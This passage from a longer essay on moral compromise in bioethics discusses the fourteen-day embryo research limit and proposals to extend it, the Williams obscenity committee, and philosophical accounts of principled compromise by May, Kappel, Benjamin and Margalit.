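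The committee's agreement therefore did not settle the matter by itself. It gave Parliament a clear limit and an argument for it, and supporters of research then spent six years winning people over. The resulting settlement lasted remarkably well. Franklin credits it with allowing British regulators to approve a series of controversial techniques, including the creation of embryonic stem cells, without the deadlock that similar proposals met in Germany and the United States. Other countries copied the limit, some in law and others in guidelines. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* lists the United States, Japan, China and the Netherlands among those that follow it.

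### The case for moving the line

In 2016 researchers kept human embryos alive for nearly two weeks, and the fourteen-day limit began to restrict what they could do. Many scientists then called for a longer limit. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines laboratories in many countries follow, took research beyond fourteen days off its list of prohibited work. It called for public discussion in each country before anyone went ahead. Its guidelines cannot override national law, so the British limit did not change.

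In 2024, the HFEA, which regulates embryo research under the 1990 Act, recommended extending the limit to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). On 8 December 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent body, recommended a maximum of 30 days. Each research team would have to justify a time limit for its own project within that maximum, and the regulator would enforce it as a condition of the licence.

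Supporters mainly cite potential medical benefits. Scientists know very little about the third and fourth weeks of human development, when the organs start to form. The bioethicist Sophia McCully has called this period a "black box". The Nuffield Council hopes that studying it will lead to fewer miscarriages, more successful IVF and a better understanding of developmental conditions. A 30-day limit would also let researchers see the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord.

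Greely, a law professor at Stanford, wrote in 2016 that he could see no line after fourteen days that would be politically acceptable or that most people would find morally acceptable. By 2022 he was proposing a limit of four or five weeks. Researchers find it very difficult to obtain miscarried or aborted embryos from those first weeks, so that is when they most need embryos grown in the laboratory, which gives his limit a natural end. But this reason has little to do with the embryo's stage of development, and it will not persuade anyone who wants to know why an embryo's claims should be weaker at day twenty-nine than at day thirty-five.

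The philosopher Elselijn Kingma argues that after about fourteen days, nobody can successfully implant a laboratory embryo in a womb, so it has no chance of becoming a baby. Blackshaw and Rodger reply that the same reasoning would permit experiments on a much older fetus outside the womb if it could not survive. The argument would also fail once somebody built an artificial womb, even for younger embryos.

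### Would an extension break a promise?

Some opponents of extending the limit oppose all embryo research, while others accept the present rule. Some in the second group think a change is premature because scientists have barely begun to study the second week. Blackshaw and Rodger also doubt that an embryo in a dish will develop after fourteen days as it would in the womb. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics, questions the forecasts of medical benefit because they come from the scientists who stand to gain most from a change. She recalls that scientists once promised cures for all manner of diseases from embryonic stem cells.

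The most damaging charge is that an extension would betray the public's trust. During the debates before the 1990 Act, some peers feared that fourteen days would be only the beginning. Warnock, who wanted the limit to stay for the time being, wrote in 2017 that extending it would seem to prove them right, particularly as nobody had asked for an extension until scientists were able to use one. Calum MacKellar of the Scottish Council on Human Bioethics had made the point more sharply in 2016, writing that Britain could not just keep banning "what is useless" and legalising "what becomes useful".

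It is unclear who made a promise to whom. Marshall and his allies never agreed to the fourteen days, so they cannot easily complain that the other side has broken a bargain. Parliament did not say that it would never amend the Act, and Franklin argues that such laws must be changeable to endure. People who disliked embryo research but tolerated it because the limit was firm have a stronger complaint. If the limit moves as soon as it obstructs research, they were relying on something that never restrained anyone. Smajdor suspects that the rule never did, and that it was perhaps only ever a symbol of what the public would accept.

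Anyone arguing for extension therefore has to explain why the new limit would hold when the old one did not. Greely at least tries to do this by arguing from scientific need. The Nuffield Council relies more on licensing, oversight and a fixed limit in law, much the same safeguards Warnock offered in 1984.

The two sides also disagree about what the public wants. The Nuffield Council drew on a public dialogue that included a citizens' summit of 110 people, and it says its safeguards reflect what participants said mattered to them. In LifeNews' *UK Scientists Want to Kill Unborn Babies With Beating Hearts for Grisly Research* (2026), the campaign group Right to Life UK objects that nobody asked the summit to vote on thirty days, and that many participants saw the existing rule as a strong basis for public acceptance of the science. The group also cites a consultation by the regulator in which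 97 per cent of the 4,563 members of the public who answered one question opposed a change in the law. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the question was about making the Act easier to amend in future and respondents were self-selected.

The Nuffield Council can only advise. When it published its recommendation in December 2026, the limit in British law was still fourteen days, and the government will have to go back to Parliament to change it.

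## How does changing the question differ from splitting the difference?

The Warnock Committee could have set its limit on embryo research at almost any number of days, so people who disagreed about the limit could compromise on a number. They could not compromise in that way on whether to allow the research at all. To make progress on that question, a committee may have to change what the two sides are arguing about.

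### Meeting in the middle

A numerical compromise needs a scale that both sides accept. Suppose one group on a hospital board wants to spend £2 million a year on fertility treatment and another wants to spend £6 million. The midpoint is £4 million. If the board gives one group more weight, perhaps because it represents more people, the result moves towards that group's figure. If the groups' preferred amounts are a and b, and the first group has a weight of w, between 0 and 1, the result is wa + (1 − w)b. With three-quarters of the weight on the lower figure, the board spends £3 million.

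Splitting the difference makes sense if each group minds a large departure from its ideal disproportionately more than a small one. If a group's loss grows with the square of the distance, the weighted average minimises the weighted total of losses. At £4 million, each group is £2 million from its ideal and loses 4 units, so the total is 8. At £2 million, one group loses nothing but the other loses 16.

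One drawback of splitting the difference is that people who expect it have a reason to exaggerate. Mary Parker Follett's lecture on business management, *Constructive Conflict* (1925), describes a wage dispute in Massachusetts. The lowest-paid women in the industry earned about $8 or $9 a week, and two of their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. Nobody could seriously have expected such a large increase at once, so the employers still did not know what the women really thought they should earn.

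In 1991 the ethics committee of the United Network for Organ Sharing tried something similar with moral values. It started from three principles for allocating organs: utility (net medical benefit), justice (fair treatment of everyone waiting) and autonomy (respect for patients' informed choices). Benjamin explains that the committee rejected a fixed ranking of the principles because any ranking would sometimes have unacceptable consequences. It also rejected relying on intuition case by case, because people's intuitions differ so much that this would lead to deadlock or to different rules at different transplant centres. The committee therefore gave utility and justice equal status and called the result "a fair and workable compromise".

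Equal status, even if it means a weight of one half each, is not enough to choose between two patients. Suppose one would gain ten years of life from a liver and has waited two months, while the other would gain six years and has waited twelve months. If a year of life and a month of waiting each earn one point, the second patient scores higher, by 18 to 12. If it takes a whole year of waiting to earn a point, the first patient scores higher, by about 10 to 7. Someone still has to decide how much waiting is worth a year of life, which is the original moral disagreement. The American transplant network has since worked on "continuous distribution", which ranks patients by a score built from several weighted factors. OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution* assesses that system by much the same principles. Published weights at least let people see the trade-off and argue about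 it.

The 1991 committee also faced a question it could not settle by balancing. The members who drafted the principles disagreed about whether alcoholic patients who had stopped drinking should compete for livers on equal terms with everyone else. They split three to two in a straw vote, and the final document set out the arguments for and against. The members could have proposed a small penalty for past drinking, but anyone who thinks past drinking should not count against a patient would regard even a small penalty as unjust.

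Splitting the difference fails completely when one side sees any step away from its ideal as a total loss. For example, supporters of embryo research might want a limit of twenty-eight days and opponents might want zero. At the midpoint of fourteen days, the supporters give up half of what they wanted. But if the opponents believe that destroying an embryo of any age is as bad as killing a child, they gain nothing, because fourteen days is as bad for them as twenty-eight.

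### Opening a different window

Follett distinguished three main ways of dealing with conflict. In domination, one side wins. In compromise, each side gives up part of what it wants. In integration, the parties find a solution that gives both of them what they wanted. In a small room in the Harvard library, another reader once wanted the window open and Follett wanted it shut. They opened a window in the next room, where nobody was sitting. This gave the other reader more air and kept the north wind off Follett, which was all that either of them wanted. Opening the window in their own room halfway would have been a compromise, and would have left Follett in a draught.

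Her advice was to find out what people really want, break the dispute into parts, and never be "bullied by an 'either-or'". She also thought compromises do not last, because each side will later try to get the rest of what it wanted. The fourteen-day limit gives this prediction some support, since scientists asked for more time once they could use it. But they did so more than twenty-five years after the Act was passed, so the compromise lasted longer than her prediction would suggest.

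The library window is an easy case because the two readers' wishes were already compatible. Follett admitted that life contains tragedies, and embryo research looks like one of them. John Marshall didn't want scientists to destroy embryos for research, and Robert Edwards wanted to do research that destroyed them. A committee can't satisfy both men by finding out more about their wishes, but it may be able to narrow their disagreement or show them more clearly what it is.

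### Is it only an argument about words?

Sometimes people who seem to disagree about the world are only using a word differently. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, takes an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Once people notice the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

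Chalmers proposes a test called the method of elimination. The parties stop using the disputed word and try to say what they disagree about without it. If they can, at least part of their dispute is real; otherwise, it was probably verbal. He allows an exception for very basic terms. People who had only one moral word, such as "good", might be unable to state a moral disagreement without it, but the disagreement would still be real.

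Members of the Warnock Committee could have applied this test by dropping the word "person" and asking whether a scientist may destroy a four-day-old embryo to study infertility. Marshall would still have said no and the majority yes, so their dispute was more than verbal. This helps explain why it continued after Warnock improved the question. Her change did remove the false hope that a biologist could answer the question for them.

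An argument about a word can also be an argument about what to do. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) imagine two cooks, Oscar and Callie, who taste the same chili. Oscar calls it spicy and Callie says it isn't, even though they may agree about how it tastes. On this analysis, each is pressing for a different standard of spiciness, and the choice may matter to them if they are about to feed a roomful of guests. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, in which speakers argue about how people should use a word simply by using it themselves.

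They think many moral disputes may work this way. Teresa Marques objects in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that negotiating over a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. A committee doesn't need to decide who is right, but it does need to notice when a choice of word will affect how someone treats a patient or an embryo, because then a ruling on the word is also a ruling on the treatment.

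### Ways to change the question

The most direct way to change the question is to replace it, as Warnock did when she asked how people ought to treat an embryo. The new question has to be one the committee can act on, and it should allow more answers than yes and no.

A committee can also add a category to the law. If the law treats every activity as either legal or forbidden, people who dislike an activity must choose between banning it and seeming to endorse it. Categories such as "legal under licence" and "legal but out of sight" let them allow it without seeming to endorse it.

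Changing the question can separate permitting a practice from approving of it. The ethicist Frans Brom, in *Engaged philosopher*, distinguishes a substantive level of public argument, where people debate whether something is right, from a governance level, where they work out practical arrangements for living with their disagreement. His example is a Nuffield Council report on animal experiments. Someone who thinks these experiments are wrong can still help write rules for them without taking back that judgment.

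Finally, a committee can divide one issue into several. The Warnock Committee did this when it considered leftover embryos separately from embryos created for research. A single vote on "embryo research" would have hidden how much its members agreed on. Dividing an issue also lets each side give way on the parts it cares about least, although that is still a compromise in the ordinary sense.

### An example with scores

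Imagine that opponents and supporters of embryo research rate three outcomes from 0 to 10. The numbers are invented.

| Outcome | Opponents | Supporters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on embryo research | 10 | 0 |
| No regulation | 0 | 7 |
| Licensed research with a fourteen-day limit and criminal penalties | 3 | 9 |

The last outcome resembles the British Act of 1990, which made it a crime to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory beyond fourteen days, as *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* notes. The opponents dislike it, but it protects older embryos and requires laboratories to be inspected. The supporters prefer a licence, even though they might seem freer without regulation, because a licence reassures the public and makes a future ban less likely. The limit also hardly restricted their research in the 1980s.

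Both sides therefore prefer licensed research to no regulation. This conclusion depends only on the order of the scores within each column, so the two sides' points need not be worth the same. Looking for a midpoint would not have revealed this shared preference. If the amount of research were the only thing at stake, supporters would always want more and opponents less, so no change could please both. Licensing also brings in public trust and legal certainty, which the supporters want too.

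The opponents still much prefer a ban. Whether they gain from an agreement depends on what would happen without one. They go from 0 to 3 if the alternative is no regulation, but fall from 10 to 3 if it is a ban. Britain had no law on embryo research when the Warnock Committee met. But by February 1985, when the Commons voted for Enoch Powell's bill, opponents had good reason to think they could get a ban, so it was rational for them not to settle for the committee's limit.

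People who reject a compromise on principle may still care a good deal about which of the remaining outcomes they get. The three members who opposed all embryo research supported setting up a regulator, so they evidently did not see every step away from a ban as a total loss. An opponent who did would score the other two outcomes at 0 each.

### A unanimous report on pornography

In 1977 the British government appointed a committee on obscenity and film censorship, chaired by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Its members included a bishop, a judge, a retired chief constable, a headmistress and the film critic of *The Times*. The committee took written evidence from 114 organisations and produced a unanimous report in 1979. Lord Gardiner told the House of Lords that such agreement was "not as common as one would like" (Hansard, 1980).

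The existing law asked whether a publication tended to "deprave and corrupt" its readers. A jury could decide that a book did this and still acquit the publisher because the book served the public good. Lord Rawlinson, who had dealt with such prosecutions as Attorney General, called this "a nonsense". Julian Petley (2009), in *Setting the censorship standard*, explains that the committee wanted to remove the terms "deprave and corrupt", "obscene" and "indecent" from the law.

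This was close to Chalmers's method of elimination. With the old words gone, the members could ask what people objected to. They separated harm from offence. Only harm proved beyond reasonable doubt could justify a ban. Offence could justify restrictions on where and how shops displayed the material, and on who could buy it. The committee found no convincing proof that reading pornography caused harm, so it proposed to ban only pornography whose production appeared to have involved physical harm or the sexual exploitation of someone under sixteen.

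People could support these proposals without approving of pornography. Gardiner mentioned a reviewer in the *Law Society's Gazette* who rejected the committee's view of the evidence and wrote of a "torrent of evil", yet found its solutions practical. Lord Halsbury, a strong critic of pornography, had proposed in 1976 that only licensed shops should sell it, and only to adults, with no window display and a government warning on the front. The Mothers' Union and the Police Superintendents' Association had also told the committee they favoured special shops. Someone who wanted to protect children and passers-by could get most of what they wanted while other adults kept their freedom to read, which comes fairly close to Follett's integration.

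Changing the question did not work for everyone. Rawlinson agreed that the law needed to change but doubted that harm alone could justify a ban. "Surely a thing can be evil in itself," he said. The committee had replaced a question about the moral quality of the material with one about its effects. Rawlinson thought the moral quality was what mattered, so he could not accept the new question without first giving up his position.

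The members had trouble keeping to their own question when they turned to films. Petley describes their shock at the sadistic scenes they watched. They conceded that research had shown no convincing link between violence on screen and violence in society, but they thought it "entirely sensible to be cautious" and recommended a state board with power to refuse films a certificate. They did not demand the proof of harm that they had demanded before banning a magazine. A. W. B. Simpson, a committee member, later wrote that the idea of harm was useful if people confined it to death, physical injury or loss of property, but that it left out another way of seeing the problem, as a conflict of values.

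The report also came out at a bad time. Margaret Thatcher's government had replaced the one that commissioned it, and newspapers called it a "pornographers' charter". In March 1981 the Home Secretary told Parliament that there was "no early prospect" of general legislation, according to Hansard (1981). The National Archives' *Committee on Obscenity and Film Censorship* says that the government did not implement the proposals and passed four narrower Acts instead, including one on indecent displays. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2015), in *Preface to this edition*, nevertheless writes that people in Britain have widely accepted the report's conclusions. The committee found terms that its own members could accept, and perhaps much of the public eventually could too, but this gave ministers no reason to take a political risk over pornography.

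### The word "pre-embryo"

Adding a category helps only if it marks a difference that matters to the dispute. The term "pre-embryo" appeared in 1986, two years after the Warnock report, and covered development up to the primitive streak, at about fourteen days. Anne McLaren, the committee's embryologist, argued in *Nature* that the embryo proper does not exist before then. The distinction had some scientific basis. *The evolution of our understanding of human development* points out that, besides the uncertainty about twins, nobody can tell before the streak forms whether a fertilised egg will lead to a pregnancy or even to a tumour.

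Opponents thought supporters had simply renamed the embryo to make the moral problem disappear. *Politicizing Science*, an article in the American religious magazine First Things, calls the new name an "Orwellian invention". Some people who favoured the research disliked the name too. First Things (2009) regards the journal *Nature* as far too keen on such research, but quotes a 1987 *Nature* editorial that called the term "a cop-out". The editorial said that a fertilised human egg deserves the name "embryo" as much as a fertilised frog's egg does.

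The choice of word had practical consequences, because a patient might well feel differently about donating a "pre-embryo" than about donating an embryo. In July 1990 Lord Kennet asked the government about consent forms for patients whose embryos might be used in research. The Interim Licensing Authority, which oversaw such research before the Act, wanted the forms to say "pre-embryo", although the Department of Health, the Medical Research Council and the Warnock Committee had all avoided the term. The minister replied that the wording was for the authority to decide (Hansard).

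In Plunkett and Sundell's terms, the supporters were proposing a way of using the word "embryo", and with it a way of treating very young embryos. Such a proposal isn't dishonest if everyone can see that it is one. But "pre-embryo" sounded like a discovery in biology, so it made a moral question look factual again, after Warnock had shown that questions of this kind were moral.

It is hard to know how much the word changed the outcome. The sociologist Michael Mulkay, whom First Things quotes, thought it might have persuaded people that the research did not involve human beings, or might have given those who already believed this a way to say so. Only the first effect would mean that the word had changed anyone's mind. *Kin or Research Material?* reports Sirnes's comparison of British and Norwegian parliamentary debates, which framed the issue differently and reached different results. This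 is consistent with the idea that framing matters, but the two countries differ in many other ways. Marieke Bigg, in *Anne McLaren and the Human Embryo Research Debates in Britain, 1982–1990*, credits McLaren with much more than a word, describing her as combining scientific, legal, clinical and emotional arguments so that people with different concerns could support the same policy.

Most scientists have since gone back to saying "embryo" for every stage, yet the fourteen-day limit is still in force. The term "pre-embryo" may have helped the 1990 Act through Parliament, but the limit has not depended on it since.

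### Telling a resolution from a form of words

Chalmers notes that there can be verbal agreements as well as verbal disputes. In a verbal agreement, two people accept the same sentence only because they understand a key word differently. This suggests testing any agreement that depends on new language by removing the new term and asking each side separately what should happen in several specific cases: who may do what, who decides, and what follows if someone breaks the rule. If their answers match in the ordinary cases, the resolution is real, even if they would give different reasons. If the answers differ, the committee has left its dispute to whoever must apply the wording.

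The fourteen-day limit is clear, because supporters and opponents would both say that a scientist who keeps an embryo alive until day sixteen has committed a crime. "Equal status" for utility and justice is only partly clear. Everyone on the organ committee would have rejected a policy that ignored fairness altogether, but they might have chosen different patients for the same liver. The drafters' disagreement over alcoholic patients does not count as ambiguity, because they said openly that they had not resolved it.

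The President's Commission's "societal obligation" to provide access to health care is a more doubtful case. Suppose a hospital turns away a man who has no insurance. If he has a right to care, he can demand it as something others owe him. If society merely has an obligation, it ought to arrange care for him, but he may have no claim of his own to press. Bayer understood the change from a right to an obligation this way, and complained that it made reform depend on powerful people recognising their duties, when reform had often come from people demanding their rights. John Arras likewise called the new wording a "retreat".

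If the commission's staff understood the phrase as Bayer did, they knowingly gave something up and reached a compromise with a clear meaning. Brody's complaint that the phrase hid a disagreement over justice is a more serious objection to the wording. Members with different views of justice could all agree that society had an obligation to the man at the hospital, and then disagree about how much treatment it owed him and who should pay.

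## Can people accept a moral compromise without counting it as a defeat?

People can understand a settlement in the same way and feel very differently about it. Everyone on the Warnock Committee knew what a fourteen-day limit on embryo research would allow. Most members thought it a sensible law, but John Marshall and two colleagues believed the research should never happen. Whether someone like Marshall can accept such a limit without feeling defeated depends on its terms and on what else that person cares about.

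### More than giving in

A party can accept a settlement without counting it as a defeat only if three conditions hold. It must prefer the settlement, by its own standards, to no agreement. It must be able to point to some part of the settlement that is there because of what it cares about most. And it must remain free to say that it disagrees and to argue for a change.

The lawyer Robert Turtle probably met all three on most of the National Commission's report on research with children. He could see that the requirement to notify Congress addressed his fear of a "kiddie draft," and he published a dissent from the one rule he could not accept.

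Someone who acquiesces has stopped resisting, perhaps out of exhaustion or fear of something worse. In *Intra-Personal Compromises*, Räikkä (2024) imagines a robber who could take a victim's whole wallet but, after hearing some threats, takes only half the cash. The victim prefers this to losing everything, so the deal passes the first test. It fails the second because the victim's main objection, that the robber has no right to any of the money, did not affect the terms.

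A compromise still has value when the people who made it remain free to argue for changing it. Räikkä compares it to a promise, which binds a person even after they no longer like the idea. A committee member can obey a rule, and expect others to obey it, while campaigning to amend it. The Victorian writer John Morley, whom Spang discusses, thought it legitimate to hold a view without forcing it on others, but not to pretend to accept what one believes false.

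People can regret a concession without counting the compromise as a defeat. In Räikkä's *When Is It Hard to Compromise?* (2025), the seller of an old apartment gets a little less than she thinks it is worth. She regrets the concession but may be glad of the sale. Moral disputes are more complicated because each side thinks the other is mistaken. If one friend wants to spend Sunday mornings at church and another wants to visit her sick mother, neither has to think the other is wrong. But a doctor who believes medicine A is best for a patient will think a colleague who prefers medicine B is mistaken. The two doctors may still agree to try A for three days and then B for six, but each will think the patient is getting second-best treatment.

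### Keeping one's integrity

The word "compromise" can also mean betrayal. *In Defence of Moral Pluralism and Compromise in Health Care Networks* gives the example of a policeman caught stealing, who has compromised his integrity. People with integrity are supposed to stand by their principles even when they lose something by it, so giving way on a principle looks like a failure of character.

Martin Benjamin answered this charge in his book *Splitting the Difference* (1990). His argument runs roughly as follows:

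1. A person's integrity depends on the whole set of values she lives by, and no single value makes up the set.
2. For many people, the set includes living peacefully and respectfully with others who reasonably disagree.
3. Sometimes a decision can't wait, and no available option honours every value in the set.
4. A compromise may then honour the set as a whole better than either insisting or surrendering would.
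5. A person who compromises in those circumstances can therefore keep her integrity.

*Reasons to Redefine Moral Distress* quotes a similar list of circumstances that favour compromise, from the bioethicist Richard Huxtable. The list includes uncertainty about facts and values, limited resources, the need to decide, and "an ongoing relationship with one's moral opponents". For example, a nurse and a surgeon who disagree about one patient will have to treat another together the next morning, and both may value being able to do so.

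The second premise is the weak point. Someone who believes that a practice kills children may value good relations with her colleagues and still think them a trivial reason for allowing it. Benjamin acknowledged this difficulty, writing that because most opponents of abortion have a deeply religious identity, one could not "persuade them to compromise without changing them into different people". He hoped to find political and philosophical ways round this, but he had described people who could not compromise on abortion without losing their integrity.

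His argument could also excuse too much, since anyone who gives in can claim afterwards to have valued peace all along. The claim is more believable if the person has given something up for peace before, especially while winning.

### A politician with all the votes

Benjamin tries to show that compromising on a moral question can be permissible. Many philosophers go further, holding that reasonable disagreement is itself a moral reason to compromise. May (2005) argues in *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy* that reasonable disagreement is never such a reason.

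May imagines a politician called Jane whose policy lets women have an abortion for any reason in the first two trimesters, without compulsory consultations or waiting periods. The state funds abortions but takes no position on whether they are ethical. In the example, this is the best policy, Jane's party has just won a decisive election, and her opponents are sincere and reasonable. May asks whether she should give them part of what they want.

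If other people show someone that the policy she supports has a flaw, she should change it. May calls this correction. She loses nothing, because she now thinks the new policy is better. She compromises only if other people's disagreement leads her to accept a policy she still thinks is worse. She has a pragmatic reason to do this if she needs their votes or fears violence. A principled reason would have to apply even when she needs nothing from them and has nothing to fear.

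May considers four principled reasons for compromise and rejects them all. One is that abortion is a complex question and Jane might be wrong. But a halfway policy might be wrong too, and reasonable people will dispute it just as much. Another is that she owes her opponents respect. May replies that she can show respect by answering their arguments, avoiding insults and working with them on other issues.

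Some people say that a democratic government should accommodate all its citizens. May agrees that people should include their opponents in the debate, but denies that they must include their opponents' opinions in the law. The principle of reciprocity might also require terms that everyone can accept. But May thinks fairness is about how a policy distributes benefits and burdens, and a fair policy can still offend some reasonable people's moral beliefs.

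May also examines a compromise suggested by the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, in which only the taxes of people who support abortion rights would pay for abortions. Suppose each side pays $50 million in tax, and the government spends $10 million on abortions and $90 million on everything else. Supporters' taxes would cover the abortions and $40 million of the other spending, and opponents' taxes would cover the remaining $50 million. Everyone would pay the same tax as before, and the government would buy the same things. May calls the change "entirely cosmetic". The accounts would reflect an opponent's wish to have no part in abortion, but her taxes would make the same spending possible as before.

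May is right that we have no special reason to think the middle position is true, and that people can respect their opponents without conceding anything. His general conclusion is less secure because, as he acknowledges, rejecting four arguments doesn't rule out a fifth. He also makes his case easier to argue by stipulating that Jane is right, when no committee member can know that she is right.

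His conclusion leaves more room than it might seem to for people to accept a compromise without counting it as a defeat. Pragmatic reasons, in his sense, need not be selfish, and he says they are sometimes "the weightiest moral reasons a politician has". For example, an opponent of embryo research might support a strict licensing law because it will save some embryos. Her reason is pragmatic in his sense, and it comes from her own values.

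But pragmatic reasons to compromise can disappear when power changes hands. May noticed this in 2005, when opponents of abortion held power in the United States. He wrote that it would be far better if these opponents thought they had a principled reason to preserve *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that protected abortion rights until the court overturned it in 2022.

### Can disagreement change what is best?

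Kappel (2018), in *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise*, accepts much of this. Once Jane has taken everything into account and found the best policy, she can't also have an overriding reason to prefer another. But he thinks the disagreement itself can affect which policy is best.

In his example, Adele believes that an early fetus has no moral standing of its own, and Betty believes that it has full moral standing. Both care about women's autonomy and health, and about treating their fellow citizens with respect. Each starts with a confidence of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Then each sees that the other is just as thoughtful and knows the same arguments. At least one of them has made a mistake, and neither can be sure which, so each lowers her confidence to 0.6.

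Lower confidence does not by itself favour a compromise, since Betty still has more confidence in her own view than in any view between hers and Adele's. Kappel therefore adds the Reduced Weight Principle: when people become less confident in a moral belief, they should give less weight to the considerations it picks out. The values that Betty shares with Adele then count for relatively more.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how this could work. Betty is choosing between a ban on abortion and a law that permits it early in pregnancy. The fetus's standing would count 10 points towards a ban if she were certain of it, and proportionally less if she were not. Women's autonomy counts 4 points towards the permissive law, and accommodating her fellow citizens counts another 3. The ban wins by 9 to 7 if her confidence is 0.9, but loses by 6 to 7 if it is 0.6. Without the 3 points for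 accommodation, the ban would still win at 0.6, by 6 to 4, so at that level of confidence her concern for people who disagree with her decides the matter.

Kappel partly concedes the objection that Betty has changed her mind and is no longer compromising. But he points out that she still believes the fetus has full standing, and that she could go back to supporting a ban if she convinced Adele. She can regret the permissive law and still think it the best one for now. This is very close to accepting the law without counting it as a defeat, and it does not depend on Betty being too weak to get her way.

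The argument depends on the stakes. If the fetus's standing counted for 100 points, it would still count for 60 after Betty's confidence fell, and the other 7 points would make no difference. Marshall and his two allies saw uncertainty as a reason for caution, and wanted to ban embryo research because nobody could satisfactorily determine an embryo's status.

Nothing guarantees that both sides will make concessions, either. Kappel considers the lack of bargaining in his account an advantage because it keeps principled compromise separate from deal-making. But if Betty becomes less certain and Adele does not, Betty will make all the concessions, and her friends may well call that a defeat.

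### Was the election fair?

The philosopher Daniel Weinstock challenges a different part of May's story, Jane's victory. May assumes that a party with a democratic mandate may carry out its whole programme. Weinstock replies that real democracies always fall short of giving every citizen an equal say, so a winning party probably owes part of its power to unfair advantages. It can make up for this by giving the losers some of what they wanted. Jane would then have a principled reason to compromise even though she needs nobody's vote.

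This is a good reply to May, but it supports concessions only to people who are politically disadvantaged, as *Must We Compromise?* (Blog of the APA, 2025) points out. If a rich and well-connected lobby loses an election, giving it half of what it wanted would make politics less equal. The ability to strike deals also depends on contacts that some groups lack. Christian Rostbøll holds that compromise treats opponents as fellow rulers. *Must We Compromise?* argues that this view is most convincing for permanent minorities, who would otherwise never influence the law, and much weaker for large parties that take turns in office.

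Weinstock's argument also doesn't establish how large the concession should be or what it should concern. Suppose Jane's party won because it had more money for advertising. That is a reason to limit campaign spending, but it is not obvious why the remedy should burden women seeking abortions.

The argument may work better for committees than for parliaments. Jane's party won an election, but nobody elected the nine members of the Warnock Committee who wanted to let scientists create embryos for research. A different minister might have appointed people who would have outvoted them. So a narrow majority of appointees has good reason to doubt that it is entitled to everything it wants.

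*What Does Morality Require When We Disagree?* offers another reply to May. Most of us think we have a moral reason to accept democratic decisions that we oppose. If so, disagreement can change what we ought to do, and principled compromise is possible too. But the article groups compromise with voting, delegating to experts and flipping a coin. A committee that voted might satisfy that moral reason just as well as one that compromised.

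### Compromises that nobody should make

The philosopher Avishai Margalit argues that no one, however tolerant, should accept a "rotten" compromise. He defines this as a compromise that helps to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, one that rules by cruelty and humiliation. According to Spang, he holds that not even peace between nations can justify one. All other compromises, including some shabby ones, should be judged case by case. Margalit's example of a rotten compromise is the Munich agreement of 1938, mainly because Hitler signed it.

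Margalit's ban on rotten compromises makes an exception for deals that save a regime's own victims. In 1944 Adolf Eichmann offered to exchange the lives of a million Hungarian Jews for ten thousand trucks. Wendt (2024), in *The limits of compromise*, notes that Margalit would not have called the deal rotten if the Allies had accepted.

Wendt doubts that compromise has any special limits. He asks whether a proposal would still be wrong if nobody disagreed about it. Propping up a cruel regime would be wrong even then, so its being a compromise isn't what makes it wrong. The ordinary rules against killing, lying and stealing limit what people may agree to, just as they limit everything else people do.

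Hardly anything a committee proposes would count as a rotten compromise in Margalit's sense. A state that licenses embryo research, for example, is not an inhuman regime. But if a member believes that the research kills human beings, the ordinary rule against killing gives her enough reason to refuse, and her colleagues can answer her only by arguing about the embryo's moral status.

Before the 1994 election, South Africa's main parties agreed on an interim constitution that promised a share of the cabinet to every party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly. May finds this compromise acceptable because coalition government violates no basic democratic principle. He rejects the American compromises of 1820 and 1850, which allowed slavery in Missouri and in the New Mexico territory. Perhaps opponents of slavery could not have prevented this, but he thinks being unavoidable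 would not make the deals acceptable.

Enslaved people had no part in the American deals. The political theorist Ford, whose work Spang reviews, argues that theories of compromise pay too little attention to such third parties. From their point of view, a representative who compromises her principles when nobody has forced her to is supporting an injustice against them. Committees nearly always decide about people who are not in the room, such as sick children, future patients and, on some views, embryos. A settlement may be unjust to those people even if every committee member accepts it without counting it as a defeat.

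### What compromises do to later arguments

A compromise can also mislead people who were not involved in it. In *The Epistemic Costs of Compromise in Bioethics*, Devolder and Douglas define compromise in ethical debate narrowly, as defending a middle position for practical reasons without believing it is the one most likely to be correct. Suppose an adviser thinks doctors may take organs from the dead whatever their wishes were. She compromises if she tells the government that doctors may do so only when they can reasonably presume consent, because ministers might accept that and it would save lives.

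When a committee member defends a compromise, other people may treat her statement as evidence that the position is right. Hikers have good reason to believe a meteorologist who predicts rain, but not if she predicts it only to please farmers. It helps if the member is open about her motives, though perhaps not for long, because later writers may repeat the position and forget why anyone defended it.

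Devolder and Douglas think this may have happened with embryonic stem cells. At first the main choice was between banning the research and treating it like research on any other human cells. Then a middle position became popular. It allowed scientists to take stem cells from embryos left over from IVF, but not from embryos created for research. Later writers looked for a compromise between that position and a ban, and proposed that scientists could use stem cells from leftover embryos but not extract the cells. If 0 is a ban and 100 is the most permissive view, the first compromise is at 50 and the second is at 25. The permissive view had dropped out of the discussion without anyone needing to refute it.

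They also suggest that compromises lower intellectual standards. People design compromises to win support, so these tend to be more complicated and less consistent than positions people hold because they believe them. A newcomer who can't tell the two apart may conclude that the whole field tolerates muddle, just as someone who joins a football game in the park may not realise that half the players are only there to relax, and may stop trying hard.

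Both effects are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. Devolder and Douglas admit that it is hard to reconstruct people's motives in the stem cell debate and to find hard evidence that standards have fallen. The Warnock Committee offers some evidence against their example, because four of its members accepted research on leftover embryos but dissented from the proposal to create new ones. They gained nothing obvious by dissenting, so they probably believed in the distinction.

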